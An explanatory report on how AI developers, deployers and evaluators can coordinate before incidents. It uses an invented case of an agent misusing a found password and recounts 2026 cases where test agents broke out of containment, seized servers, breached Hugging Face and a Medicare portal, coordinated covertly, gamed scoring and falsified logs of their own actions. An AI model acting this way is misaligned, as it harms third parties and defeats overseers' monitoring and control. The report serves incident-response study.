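# How AI Developers, Deployers and Safety Evaluators Can Coordinate Before a Crisis

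## Who has to coordinate, and what can be settled in advance

Pre-crisis coordination means that separate organisations agree on roles, procedures and responses before an incident. Nuclear safety, public health and cybersecurity have such arrangements, so operators know whom to notify and what terms to use. Much of this is missing in artificial intelligence (AI). In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) finds no shared vocabulary for failures that spread from one field to another, no agreed path for escalating them, and no common knowledge of how the main actors would behave once their internal warnings were triggered.

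Coordination is difficult largely because the work is split among organisations. One company trains a model, another builds a product on it, a third tests the product, a fourth owns the computers, and any damage may fall on a fifth that has never dealt with the others.

### An invented incident

A software company sells an agent, a program in which an AI model takes actions by itself. This agent chases unpaid invoices by reading mail, logging in to payment portals and sending reminders. The company pays the developer that owns the model for access through an API, the interface over which outside software sends requests to the model. Before signing a large contract, the company hires an evaluator to test whether the agent will misuse passwords it comes across. The evaluator builds a mock company network on rented cloud machines and starts the agent there on a Friday evening.

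One address in the mock network is real. Somebody copied it into the test files by mistake, and it leads to a freight company's customer portal. The agent finds a password that works, logs in, reads some shipping records and creates a second account for itself. At 10:40 a member of the evaluator's staff notices an unfamiliar host name in the transcript. She does not know whether the freight company agreed to take part, whether the agent is still in its system, or whom to call.

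The story is invented, though several events of 2026 resemble it in outline.

### What each party can see and do

A developer trains an AI model and controls its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Only the developer can watch the API requests from all its customers at once, but on that Friday it would see only a busy account and could not tell a real freight portal from a mock one. It also has the broadest powers to intervene. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a provider can, for example, revoke API access, isolate the servers that run the model, restrict what agents may do, or go back to an earlier version that it trusts. It can also stop work on a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes pausing internal training and holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when the company needed more time to meet its own safety standards. A developer loses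 most of these powers once it publishes the weights, because outsiders can then copy the model, retrain it and remove its safety layers (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026).

The software company is a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses a model in a product, service or internal system, whether or not it built the model. A developer whose own staff use its model is therefore also a deployer, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, calls this internal deployment. The deployer knows what instructions and passwords it gave the agent. It can switch off the application for every customer, and it holds logs that the developer may never see.

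An evaluator tests a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and may be a contractor, a non-profit or a government institute. In the incident, only the evaluator knows which addresses belonged to the test, so only it can recognise the freight portal as a mistake. It can stop the run and keep a copy of the whole environment as evidence.

Cloud providers can see traffic leaving the machines they rent out, usually without knowing what it means, and can cut a machine off from the internet even if they can't reach the customer. *Deployment corrections* (2023), an early incident-response framework for advanced models, has an appendix on computing power as an additional point of oversight for such cases.

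Governments know less than developers and deployers about any one system, but they can see more of the whole field. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) observes that developers and deployers monitor using the operational data they have, while regulators and public incident databases can pick up events they miss. A government can also open a criminal investigation or warn an entire industry, which a company with competitors is badly placed to do.

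The freight company may be the first to notice an intruder, but it probably won't know that the intruder is an AI agent. Only the freight company can close the second account, judge how sensitive the shipping records were and tell its customers about them. It is also the only party that has no contract with any of the others.

The law alone does not settle this. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, assigns roles using the definitions in the European Union's AI Act. Its coding rules treat a person who tests a system already on the market as that system's deployer. Under those rules, the evaluator is the deployer, the software company is the provider of the agent, and the developer is an upstream provider that supplied a component. A research team wrote the rules to sort cases, and no court has to follow them. Still, the three organisations could each believe in good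 faith that another had the duty to report. Even where the duty is clear, the order of reporting may not suit the case. For serious incidents with systems that the Act classes as high-risk, Article 26(5) has the deployer inform the provider first and then the authorities. *The Law of Stop* (2026) proposes informing both at the same time, but neither sequence includes the freight company.

### Prevention, preparation, response and learning

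Prevention is work meant to stop an accident. In the incident, it would have been a second person checking the list of addresses, or a firewall that blocked the agent from reaching anything outside the mock network. Response is what people do once the agent is in the freight company's portal. Learning is what they change afterwards, for instance when other evaluators check their own test files for real addresses. Preparation, like prevention, happens beforehand, but it assumes that prevention will sometimes fail. Having a telephone number for the freight company would have shortened the time the agent spent in its portal, though it would not have kept the agent out.

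Pre-crisis coordination is the part of preparation that no organisation can do alone. A company can write its own emergency plan, but it needs its cloud provider's agreement on how the provider will respond to an emergency outside working hours.

Mengesha concedes that prevention still comes out ahead in calculations about the very worst outcomes. But he argues that additional effort would do more good in preparing to manage a crisis jointly, because there are few proposals for doing so. Work on AI governance already covers testing, usage limits and audits extensively, and monitoring and incident reporting have begun to get attention. He adds that even prevention that is about 99% reliable is unlikely to contain everything. In tests like the one above, a safeguard with that reliability would fail about ten times in a thousand runs.

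### What a frontier AI safety policy contains

The best-known rules that AI companies have written about severe danger are frontier AI safety policies, in which a developer publishes which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write such policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published one.

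Most of them centre on a capability threshold, which is something a model might become able to do, such as helping a person with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon. The developer tests its models for that ability. If a model comes close, the policy requires certain safeguards, some to protect the weights from theft and others to limit what users can get out of the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these arrangements "if-then commitments". A policy may also state when the company will hold back a release or stop training, how often it tests, who oversees the decisions and how the policy itself may change. All twelve policies in METR's comparison include safeguards on deployment, nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development.

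Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company will not release a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risk. At the "Critical" level, it requires safeguards while the model is still in development. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, recommends these safeguards.

None of the nine elements in METR's comparison is an arrangement with another organisation for what to do if safeguards fail. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) comes closer by including contingency planning for emergencies in its definition of a safety policy, but a company's own contingency plan is not an agreement with another organisation.

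### Why one company's trigger is no guide for the others

A trigger is an observation that, by prior agreement, obliges someone to act. The triggers in a safety policy oblige the company that wrote it. If OpenAI announces that a new model has reached the High capability level for cyber attacks, a competitor learns little more than that OpenAI's own policy now requires it to have certain safeguards.

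A company that learns another developer's model has crossed a risk threshold still can't tell whether its own equally skilled model has crossed one, because companies define their thresholds differently. Anterola and colleagues compare the companies' wordings. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, such as automating an attack from start to finish against a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's describes an outcome, additional expected harm on a severe scale. A model could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not yet Google DeepMind's. Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level, and Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026 without ever having set a threshold for it. Companies also often rely on private tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a model has crossed a threshold.

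The competitor also does not learn what OpenAI will do in the following week. Mengesha says the policies have clear internal triggers and named decision-making bodies, but leave out the reasoning that connects a signal to an action, namely which trade-offs the company would accept and what it would expect of others. Without that, people will have the critical conversations for the first time during the crisis.

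A company's planned response to a trigger can also change because of competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that, in the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry and will not promise to do alone. An appendix adds commitments that apply when Anthropic can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. The distinction is candid, but it makes Anthropic's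 next step depend partly on what other companies do, and Anthropic cannot see their reasoning.

Harmonised thresholds would ease some of this, but they would not have helped the freight company, because using a password left in a file is not a dangerous capability and would not have crossed any threshold.

The latest US commitments also concern each company's internal arrangements. The White House met signatories of its AI accord on 3 December 2026. The milestones reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) are an internal team and an external auditor by the end of December, then minimum internal standards and a meeting of an independent board committee by the end of January. An auditor may well find an error such as the wrong address in a test file, but the milestones do not establish who contacts whom.

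### Five things to agree beforehand

The woman at the evaluator needed several things the parties could have settled weeks earlier. Some concern roles: who may stop the run, who decides that a test has turned into an incident, and who speaks to the freight company. The evaluator can halt its own machines, but only the developer can revoke the software company's access, and only the software company knows which other customers are running the same agent that night. If they haven't agreed on who decides, each has a reason to wait for the others.

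The parties need procedures because the order of steps matters. An evaluator that wipes its cloud machines to be safe also destroys the record of what the agent did. A playbook, a written procedure for who does what and in which order in a class of incident, could require a copy of the logs before anyone deletes anything. The parties also need to agree on terms. The software company might want to call the episode a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, while the freight company would call it a break-in. The choice of term may determine who must be told.

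Channels for warnings can also be set up in advance. Someone has to answer the developer's emergency number outside working hours, and the evaluator's contract has to let her describe a client's product to the owner of a system it has just entered. A good channel would also reach people outside this test, because another evaluator may be using the same files.

A tabletop exercise, in which participants meet to talk through an invented incident as it unfolds, would show whether these arrangements work. In an afternoon, it might reveal, for example, that the evaluator's only contact at the developer is a sales manager.

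Commitments are promises about what an organisation will do when a trigger occurs. A developer might promise to suspend an agent's access within an hour of a credible report from an evaluator, and to say in advance what it regards as credible. Mengesha recommends a modest version that he calls "note-exchange", in which companies, cloud providers and regulators share their if-then reasoning with one another before anything happens, possibly through a public registry. He thinks this openness might substantially improve coordination even without legal force. His argument draws on theory and other industries, and nobody has yet tried the approach with AI companies at any scale.

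The central question is how much of this organisations can build before a disaster gives them a reason to. Mengesha reports that many researchers expect harmful incidents or near misses will have to come first, because only they make costly measures politically possible. He replies that the possible harm is growing while the time to respond shrinks, so learning by doing, as older industries did, may be undesirable or too slow. Companies can sometimes act together early. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google jointly backing stronger encryption before anyone had turned their latest findings into a practical attack. But the signatories gave up little by making that statement. An emergency telephone number is cheap, whereas a promise to cut off a paying customer or hold back a finished model can cost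 a great deal and may hand business to a rival, so the answer is unlikely to be the same for all five.

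## What learning by trial and error costs

Most organisations become safer by making mistakes and correcting them. If that were good enough for AI, the parties in the hypothetical incident would not need to agree on much beforehand. They could get through their first crisis without a plan and draw up a list of emergency contacts afterwards.

Trial and error works well when mistakes are small, quickly noticed and reversible. A company that sends a software update to one in a hundred customers, gets complaints within the hour and restores the old version has learned something and done little harm. In *Averting Catastrophe*, a study of how the United States regulates dangerous technologies, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) accept that complicated decisions always involve some trial and error, since analysis cannot remove the uncertainty at the outset. But they describe four features of environmental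 hazards that make trial and error a poor method. A single trial can put billions of people at risk. Some damage is irreversible or nearly so, such as a contaminated aquifer that takes centuries to recover. Evidence can also take decades to accumulate. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about 25 years, and evidence on lead and asbestos took longer. Finally, there may be more hazards than anyone can monitor, as with the more than 60,000 chemicals then in commercial use in the United States.

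Trial and error suits only some AI errors. The intrusion in the invented incident harmed one firm, which could close the second account the same evening. But the evaluator found out only because somebody happened to read a transcript. Otherwise, the account might have stayed open for months. By contrast, publishing a model's weights is close to irreversible, and a hidden flaw in a widely used model could do damage in many places before anyone connected the cases.

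Regulators can also cope with uncertainty without waiting for accidents. Morone and Woodhouse found that American regulators had used several sensible strategies, though they had expected to find the job done badly. The strategies included limiting the damage in case prevention fails, assuming the worst where knowledge is poor, testing for harm before it appears, and deciding which risks deserve attention first. Even the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, exposed people within fifty miles to an average of less than 1% of the background radiation they receive in a year. Morone and Woodhouse allow that luck might explain the good American record, or that some of the harm has yet to emerge. Their cases show that there are alternatives to trial and error, but show less clearly how much those alternatives improved safety.

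### Wildavsky's case against anticipation

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that modern societies already tried too hard to prevent accidents. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he contrasted anticipation, which means predicting a harm and stopping it from happening, with resilience, which means coping with harm once it has occurred and learning from it. He conceded that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but argued that resilience is usually the better choice.

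His main reason is that anticipation requires people to know so much. *Risk and Safety*, a short statement of the theory by Wildavsky and Wildavsky, says that anticipation works only if people know what the harm will be, how probable it is and which remedy is effective. They seldom know all of this. If they guess wrong, they spend money and effort on a danger that never comes, which leaves less for dealing with the actual harm. Resilience relies on resources that are useful in almost any emergency, such as organisational capacity, knowledge, wealth and good communications.

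*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a critical review of the book, sets out the three principles behind this. The first is that certainty is never available. The second is that the same objects and actions bring both safety and harm, so banning a risky product also forgoes whatever safety it would have brought. The third, which Wildavsky called the rule of sacrifice, is that a whole system stays stable only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail. On this view, a market in which weak firms go bankrupt adapts better than one in which the state rescues them all. Wildavsky called the opposite policy "trial without error", and also used the phrase as the title of a letter about Three Mile Island. In that letter, dated four days after the accident began, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the breakdown refuted his view, because accidents happen and risk is part of life.

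He favored anticipation only when people could predict the change well and also knew what to do about it. If only one of these conditions held, he leaned towards resilience, because a preventive measure might do more harm than good.

However, the rule of sacrifice works only if the whole survives the failure of a part and that failure does not bring down the part's backups. Short calls this caveat critical. It is doubtful that these conditions hold for AI, where many products depend on a few models. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, warn that a simultaneous failure across the major AI providers could disable dependent systems worldwide, from banking to food distribution. Keeping a second supplier in reserve does little for a deployer if both suppliers fail at once.

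Short also objects that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms for society as a whole and pays little attention to who bears them. The freight company, for example, never agreed to be part of a trial. Short also disputes Wildavsky's inference from rising safety that the benefits of new technologies must outweigh their dangers. He argues that some of that safety came from extensive monitoring of public health, which governments might never have undertaken if they had followed Wildavsky's preferences.

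These objections weaken the general theory but not the part about knowledge, which is more compatible with pre-crisis coordination than it first appears. An emergency number that someone answers at night adds to resilience in Wildavsky's sense, since it helps with incidents that nobody predicted. So does a clause that lets an evaluator talk to the owner of a system it has entered by mistake. His criticism applies much more to a forty-page playbook for one imagined attack.

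Planners can also work without a forecast. Mengesha points to Robust Decision Making, in which planners test a strategy against hundreds of plausible futures to find where it fails. They keep the actions that work across many of those futures, without having to agree on which one is likely. This answers part of Wildavsky's objection, but only for futures that someone has thought to include.

### Whether accidents are inevitable

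Wildavsky's remedy works best when people can confine a failure to one part of a system. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that people cannot do this in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that neither designers nor operators foresaw. It is tightly coupled if one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that people have little chance to intervene. Perrow expected small faults in such systems to combine sooner or later into an accident that operators could not understand in time. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, even if they are rare.

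Three Mile Island was his leading example, an accident in which no single fault was remarkable. A relief valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The operators believed the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling.

Perrow distrusted the usual remedy of adding safeguards, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. He also thought such systems need central control and drilled responses, because tight coupling leaves no time to discuss what to do, yet their complexity means the people on the spot need freedom to work out what is happening. He doubted that an organisation could provide both, and thought society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power.

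A group of researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, observed that some organisations doing very dangerous work had far fewer accidents than one would expect. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity supply, and called them high-reliability organisations. A serious accident there would do too much harm to serve as a lesson, so staff learn from small errors, which they report readily. They train constantly and keep spare people and equipment. In an emergency on a carrier's flight deck, authority can pass from the senior officer to whoever knows most about the problem, and return afterwards. If this works as described, it is an answer to Perrow's dilemma.

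Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticise both schools. One difficulty is that reliability and safety are different. An agent that chases invoices day and night without crashing is reliable, but it may also be logging in to portals it isn't authorised to use. It is also unclear what evidence would settle the dispute, because a long record without accidents may reflect good organisation or good luck, and after any accident a follower of Perrow can say that it was bound to happen.

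Perrow's theory implies that the evaluator on that Friday should expect to need a response plan, however good the firewall is, and that the plan should be simple. It also favours loosening the coupling, for example by making the agent pause before it logs in to a host it has not seen before. The high-reliability research suggests rehearsing the plan, reporting near misses and letting a junior employee stop the run without asking permission. The last suggestion only partly applies here, because everyone on an aircraft carrier serves under one captain, whereas the evaluator, the developer and the freight company have no common superior. Authority can pass between them only if they have agreed to that beforehand.

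### When preparation pays

A simple model shows what the disagreement comes down to. Let p be the probability of an incident in any year, L0 the loss if the organisations are unprepared, L1 the smaller loss if they have prepared, and C the yearly cost of staying prepared. Preparation reduces the expected yearly loss from pL0 to pL1, so it pays if

p(L0 − L1) > C.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a crisis in a given year (p) is 10%, and that a crisis would cause losses of $50 million without preparation (L0) or $20 million with it (L1). Preparation then reduces expected losses by $3 million a year. If it costs $1 million a year (C), the net gain is $2 million a year.

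Waiting means spending nothing until the first loss and paying C every year after it. The chance that no incident has happened before year t is (1 − p)^(t−1). Adding this up over ten years gives an average of about 6.5 unprepared years. Those are the only years in which the two policies differ, and each costs $2 million more without preparation, so waiting costs about $13 million more over the decade. In general, the gap is

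[p(L0 − L1) − C] × [1 − (1 − p)^10] / p.

The right-hand factor is always positive, so whichever policy is better over one year is also better over ten. If everybody knew the numbers, there would be no reason to wait for an accident, because it would not change whether preparation is worthwhile.

People wait because they do not know the numbers or what to prepare for. We can add Wildavsky's objection to the model by assuming that a plan written in advance fits only some incidents and is useless in the rest, while a plan written after a real loss always fits. With the numbers above, advance planning loses money if the plan fits fewer than one incident in three.

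| Invented assumptions | Prepare now: expected ten-year cost | Prepare after the first loss: expected ten-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| p = 10%, plan always fits | $30.0 million | $43.0 million |
| p = 2%, plan always fits | $14.0 million | $10.3 million |
| p = 10%, advance plan fits one incident in four | $44.7 million | $43.0 million |

The result also reverses when incidents are rare. In this example, waiting costs less than preparing early if the probability of an incident is below one in thirty (about 3.3%) a year. At 2%, never preparing costs $10 million, which is even less than waiting.

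The model leaves out several things that matter for AI. It treats the organisations as if they shared a single budget, although the party that pays for preparation is often not the one that benefits. It assumes that they can prepare fully in the year after the first loss, but another incident may happen while they are still negotiating. It also assumes that they survive the first loss and can use what they learned.

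Even a small chance of catastrophe can justify spending a lot on preparation. If the yearly probability is one in a thousand and preparation would avoid $10 billion of damage, it is worth spending up to $10 million a year. But the benefit depends on the difference between L0 and L1, not on the size of L0 alone. If a disaster would be just as bad with a playbook as without one, only prevention helps. Anyone can also justify almost any expense by imagining a large enough loss, so the argument needs some evidence about p and about how much the preparation would achieve, and nobody has good figures for either in the case of the worst AI accidents.

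### What accident records show about learning

Researchers have studied learning from failure in industries that have had enough accidents to analyse. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai examined orbital rocket launches around the world and found that launch organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and that what they learned from failure faded more slowly. It still faded, which is a reason to doubt that one bad accident makes an organisation permanently careful.

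How much an organisation learns also depends on what went wrong. In *Learning from Complexity* (2002), a study of US airlines, Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan found that errors with varied causes led to fewer later accidents than errors with similar causes. They argue that varied causes push people to investigate more deeply, when they might otherwise just blame the pilot. The benefit appeared mainly in specialist airlines. Organisations can also learn from one another's accidents. Madsen's *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (2009) reports that American coal mines became better at preventing disasters after their own disasters and after those at other mines.

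This evidence supports trial and error, but it comes from industries where conditions favour learning from failure. A failed launch is hard to hide. In the United States, federal investigators examine airline crashes and fatal mining accidents and publish what they find. The equipment in these industries also changes slowly enough that lessons from one year's accident still apply the next. An evaluator that finds a real address in its test files has no comparable investigator to call, and its competitors may never hear of the problem. We therefore cannot assume that the rates of learning measured in rocketry or mining apply to AI.

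### Three crises and the bodies that already existed

Crises can also force separate organisations to coordinate. Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for Chatham House, a London policy institute, think binding international rules on AI may become politically possible only after a crisis. They examine three earlier crises to see what made the responses better or worse.

The 2007–08 financial crisis wiped out more than $2 trillion in asset value and froze credit in many countries at once. Central banks and finance ministries jointly supplied emergency money, guarantees and bailouts. Governments created the Financial Stability Board to replace an existing forum, and the G20 group of large economies took on a bigger role. Chatham House concludes that the crisis mainly gave power to existing bodies. It also found that poorer countries had little say in the new rules, though they too suffered from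 the crisis.

WannaCry, ransomware that locked computer files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. It hit over 34% of the trusts that run Britain's National Health Service and cost the service £92 million. Private companies led the first response together with the National Cyber Security Centre, then a new British agency, and much of the information sharing was informal. Chatham House judges this response agile and effective, but some health trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough. An independent researcher stopped the spread on the first evening by buying a domain name. The attackers had used a known software flaw, so the damage was avoidable. Britain later centralised its response to cyber attacks, but little changed internationally, where no institution had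 jurisdiction or a mechanism ready.

An institution for coordinating the response to COVID-19 also already existed, but the World Health Organization evidently lacked the powers and trust it needed. It declared an emergency in January 2020 but could not enforce anything, and governments chose different measures, from Sweden's largely voluntary ones to China's mandatory quarantines. Disputes over the origin of the virus and over expert advice made a joint response even harder. Official counts exceed 7 million deaths, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 to 36.3 million.

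Chatham House draws four conditions for success from these cases: harm that falls on all the major powers alike, institutions with the capacity to act, a shared understanding of the cause, and concentrated authority. Three cases are weak evidence for four conditions, particularly since the same cases suggested them. "Success" here also mostly means that governments made reforms afterwards, not that they limited the damage during the crisis. The cases better support the more modest finding that people who improvised well in 2008 and 2017 did so largely through offices and contacts they already had. Even if AI governance must wait for a disaster to supply the political will, Chatham House warns that attention soon moves on, which leaves little time to design a treaty or an agency from nothing.

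### Severity and speed

Mengesha claims that severity and speed make learning by doing "undesirable or infeasible" for AI. He bases this on a comparison with older industries, which had decades to practise coordinating, and does not measure how severity or response times have changed.

Mengesha's point about severity holds for some incidents. If a first loss would be very large or permanent, and joint preparation would reduce it substantially, acting beforehand is better under both the cost model and Morone and Woodhouse's criteria. But the damage from a stray login to a shipping portal is repairable, and it would be wasteful not to learn from the incident. Mengesha also wants organisations to learn as much as they can from failures and, where possible, to learn without them.

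Fast incidents and fast-changing technology cause different problems. WannaCry spread in a day, too quickly for anyone to set up a new chain of command, which is a reason to settle roles and contacts in advance. Britain still had time to reorganise afterwards, so a fast incident does not stop institutions from learning before the next one. Learning becomes difficult if the technology changes so much between incidents that the old lesson no longer applies.

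Mengesha gives a reason to expect this. AI harms have blurred boundaries: a cyber attack might disable a biology laboratory's safety procedures, or a model might copy itself out of its developer's control without becoming any more capable. The last incident may therefore be a poor guide to the next. Imagined incidents may be poor guides too, so the argument counts against detailed advance plans as well as trial and error. It is a weaker objection to arrangements that are useful in many kinds of emergency, which Wildavsky's theory also favours.

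Organisations can still learn many of the lessons from small accidents, if they hear about each other's. If the evaluator told its competitors about its mistake, which disrupted only one freight company for a weekend, that could prompt them all to check their own test files.

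## What the incidents of 2026 showed about coordination

During 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems several times while their developers were training or testing them. Two of these cases left enough dated evidence to work out who knew what on which day. In June, an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government learned of this only in September. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

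### OpenAI's warnings before the attack

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was developer, deployer and evaluator at once. It had trained the models, ran the test and owned the isolated network where the test took place. Unlike the parties in the invented incident, it must have known who was responsible for the environment. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws.

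The first warning came in late May, about six weeks before the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 26 May, agents also found six access tokens, which work much like passwords, belonging to Hugging Face users and visible online. They used the tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July attack. It does not say when it learned of the episode or mention warning Hugging Face at the time.

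On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw agents leaving each other messages on an internal server for software packages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the server failed under the load. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software, on 6 July. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July.

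One team had seen a message board in May, and the responders had seen it on 27 June, but the leaders directing the July response did not realise that it existed or understand why it mattered. The people who could have kept the tests switched off therefore lacked information that their colleagues had. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

### Two companies, one attack

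Between Saturday 11 July and Monday 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face caught the intrusion with an AI system that sorts security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, stated that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish. The company did not know which model the agents used. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and recommended that users replace their access tokens.

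When Hugging Face investigated the attack, it first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, and ran it on its own machines. It advises other defenders to choose and vet such a model before they need it. Developers could also agree in advance how recognised investigators get past the filters, so that victims do not have to look for another model during an attack.

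On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's agents were still active that day, and neither company knew that the agents were the attackers.

OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on 19 July. The next day, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them, and that its own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account. These matches persuaded OpenAI that its agents were probably responsible, and it told Hugging Face the same day. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that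 it was unclear whether Hugging Face would now withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first saw the server's name. If Hugging Face already had it on 17 July, the two companies could have made the connection three days sooner by comparing such clues. That might have helped OpenAI more than Hugging Face, because Hugging Face's attackers had done most of their work by then, while agents did not take administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters until 19 July.

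The attack also affected organisations that had no part in the test. Agents took over a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal and used it to reach Hugging Face. They stored stolen material in a user's account at a service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1". OpenAI gives no date for warning either account holder. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised.

Both companies later revised what they had published. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI added information about the limited use of four accounts on outside services. He does not consider such revisions a failure if the companies date them and do not change their claims silently. An organisation that receives an early warning should expect some of the details to change.

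### The access METR and Redwood had

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could not question the model that did most of the attacking or take data directly from OpenAI's systems, but OpenAI supplied more data several times when they asked. They accepted no fee but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to an OpenAI model for their analysis.

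They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, since many of them had tasks that the intended method could not solve.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. All the cases the investigators found were small trials and easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler ones. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. An organisation that receives another's logs after an incident may therefore need an independent way to check them, such as its own network records.

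The investigators had generous access to data but agreed to a narrow set of questions. The agreement covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. Six of the seven agreed questions concerned the models, their instructions and their behaviour. The seventh, which OpenAI asked for, was whether the test had contributed to the incident. The agreement excluded the quality of the safeguards, the extent of the damage and OpenAI's handling of the incident. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in places they mark.

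METR and Redwood did not examine why the alert of 27 June failed to stop the tests, or whether OpenAI could have warned Hugging Face sooner. CrowdStrike, a security company hired by OpenAI's lawyers, checked key findings of OpenAI's own investigation. Still, the public account of who knew what inside OpenAI comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

### Twelve weeks of silence about the Medicare portal

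The Medicare case is better documented, because the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November, at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets them out day by day. Early on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent already had internet access for its task, so it did not escape from a sealed test.

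OpenAI came across the Medicare breach while reviewing past misbehaviour by its models. The review, which began after the Hugging Face attack, covered billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August.

OpenAI did not tell the Australian government for another four weeks, although it had senior contacts there. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, in California in early September, about a week before the company notified the government, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is unclear whether Altman had heard of the breach by then.

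OpenAI's notice arrived at 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September, in an email to an address where the public can report security flaws to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. OpenAI described what the model had done, said it had no evidence that the model had seen patient records, and offered a briefing. Services Australia found the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. After the weekend, staff began to test whether the flaw was real. They confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the national cyber intelligence agency, at 5.26 pm, and took the portal offline at 6 pm.

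OpenAI's choice of inbox probably slowed the response. The inbox was a sensible place to report a flaw, but OpenAI was also reporting that its own agent had already used the flaw to get in. Services Australia treated the message as a report of a possible vulnerability and set out to verify it, as is normal for a tip from a stranger. With a named contact at OpenAI, the agency could have asked for the supporting evidence that Friday.

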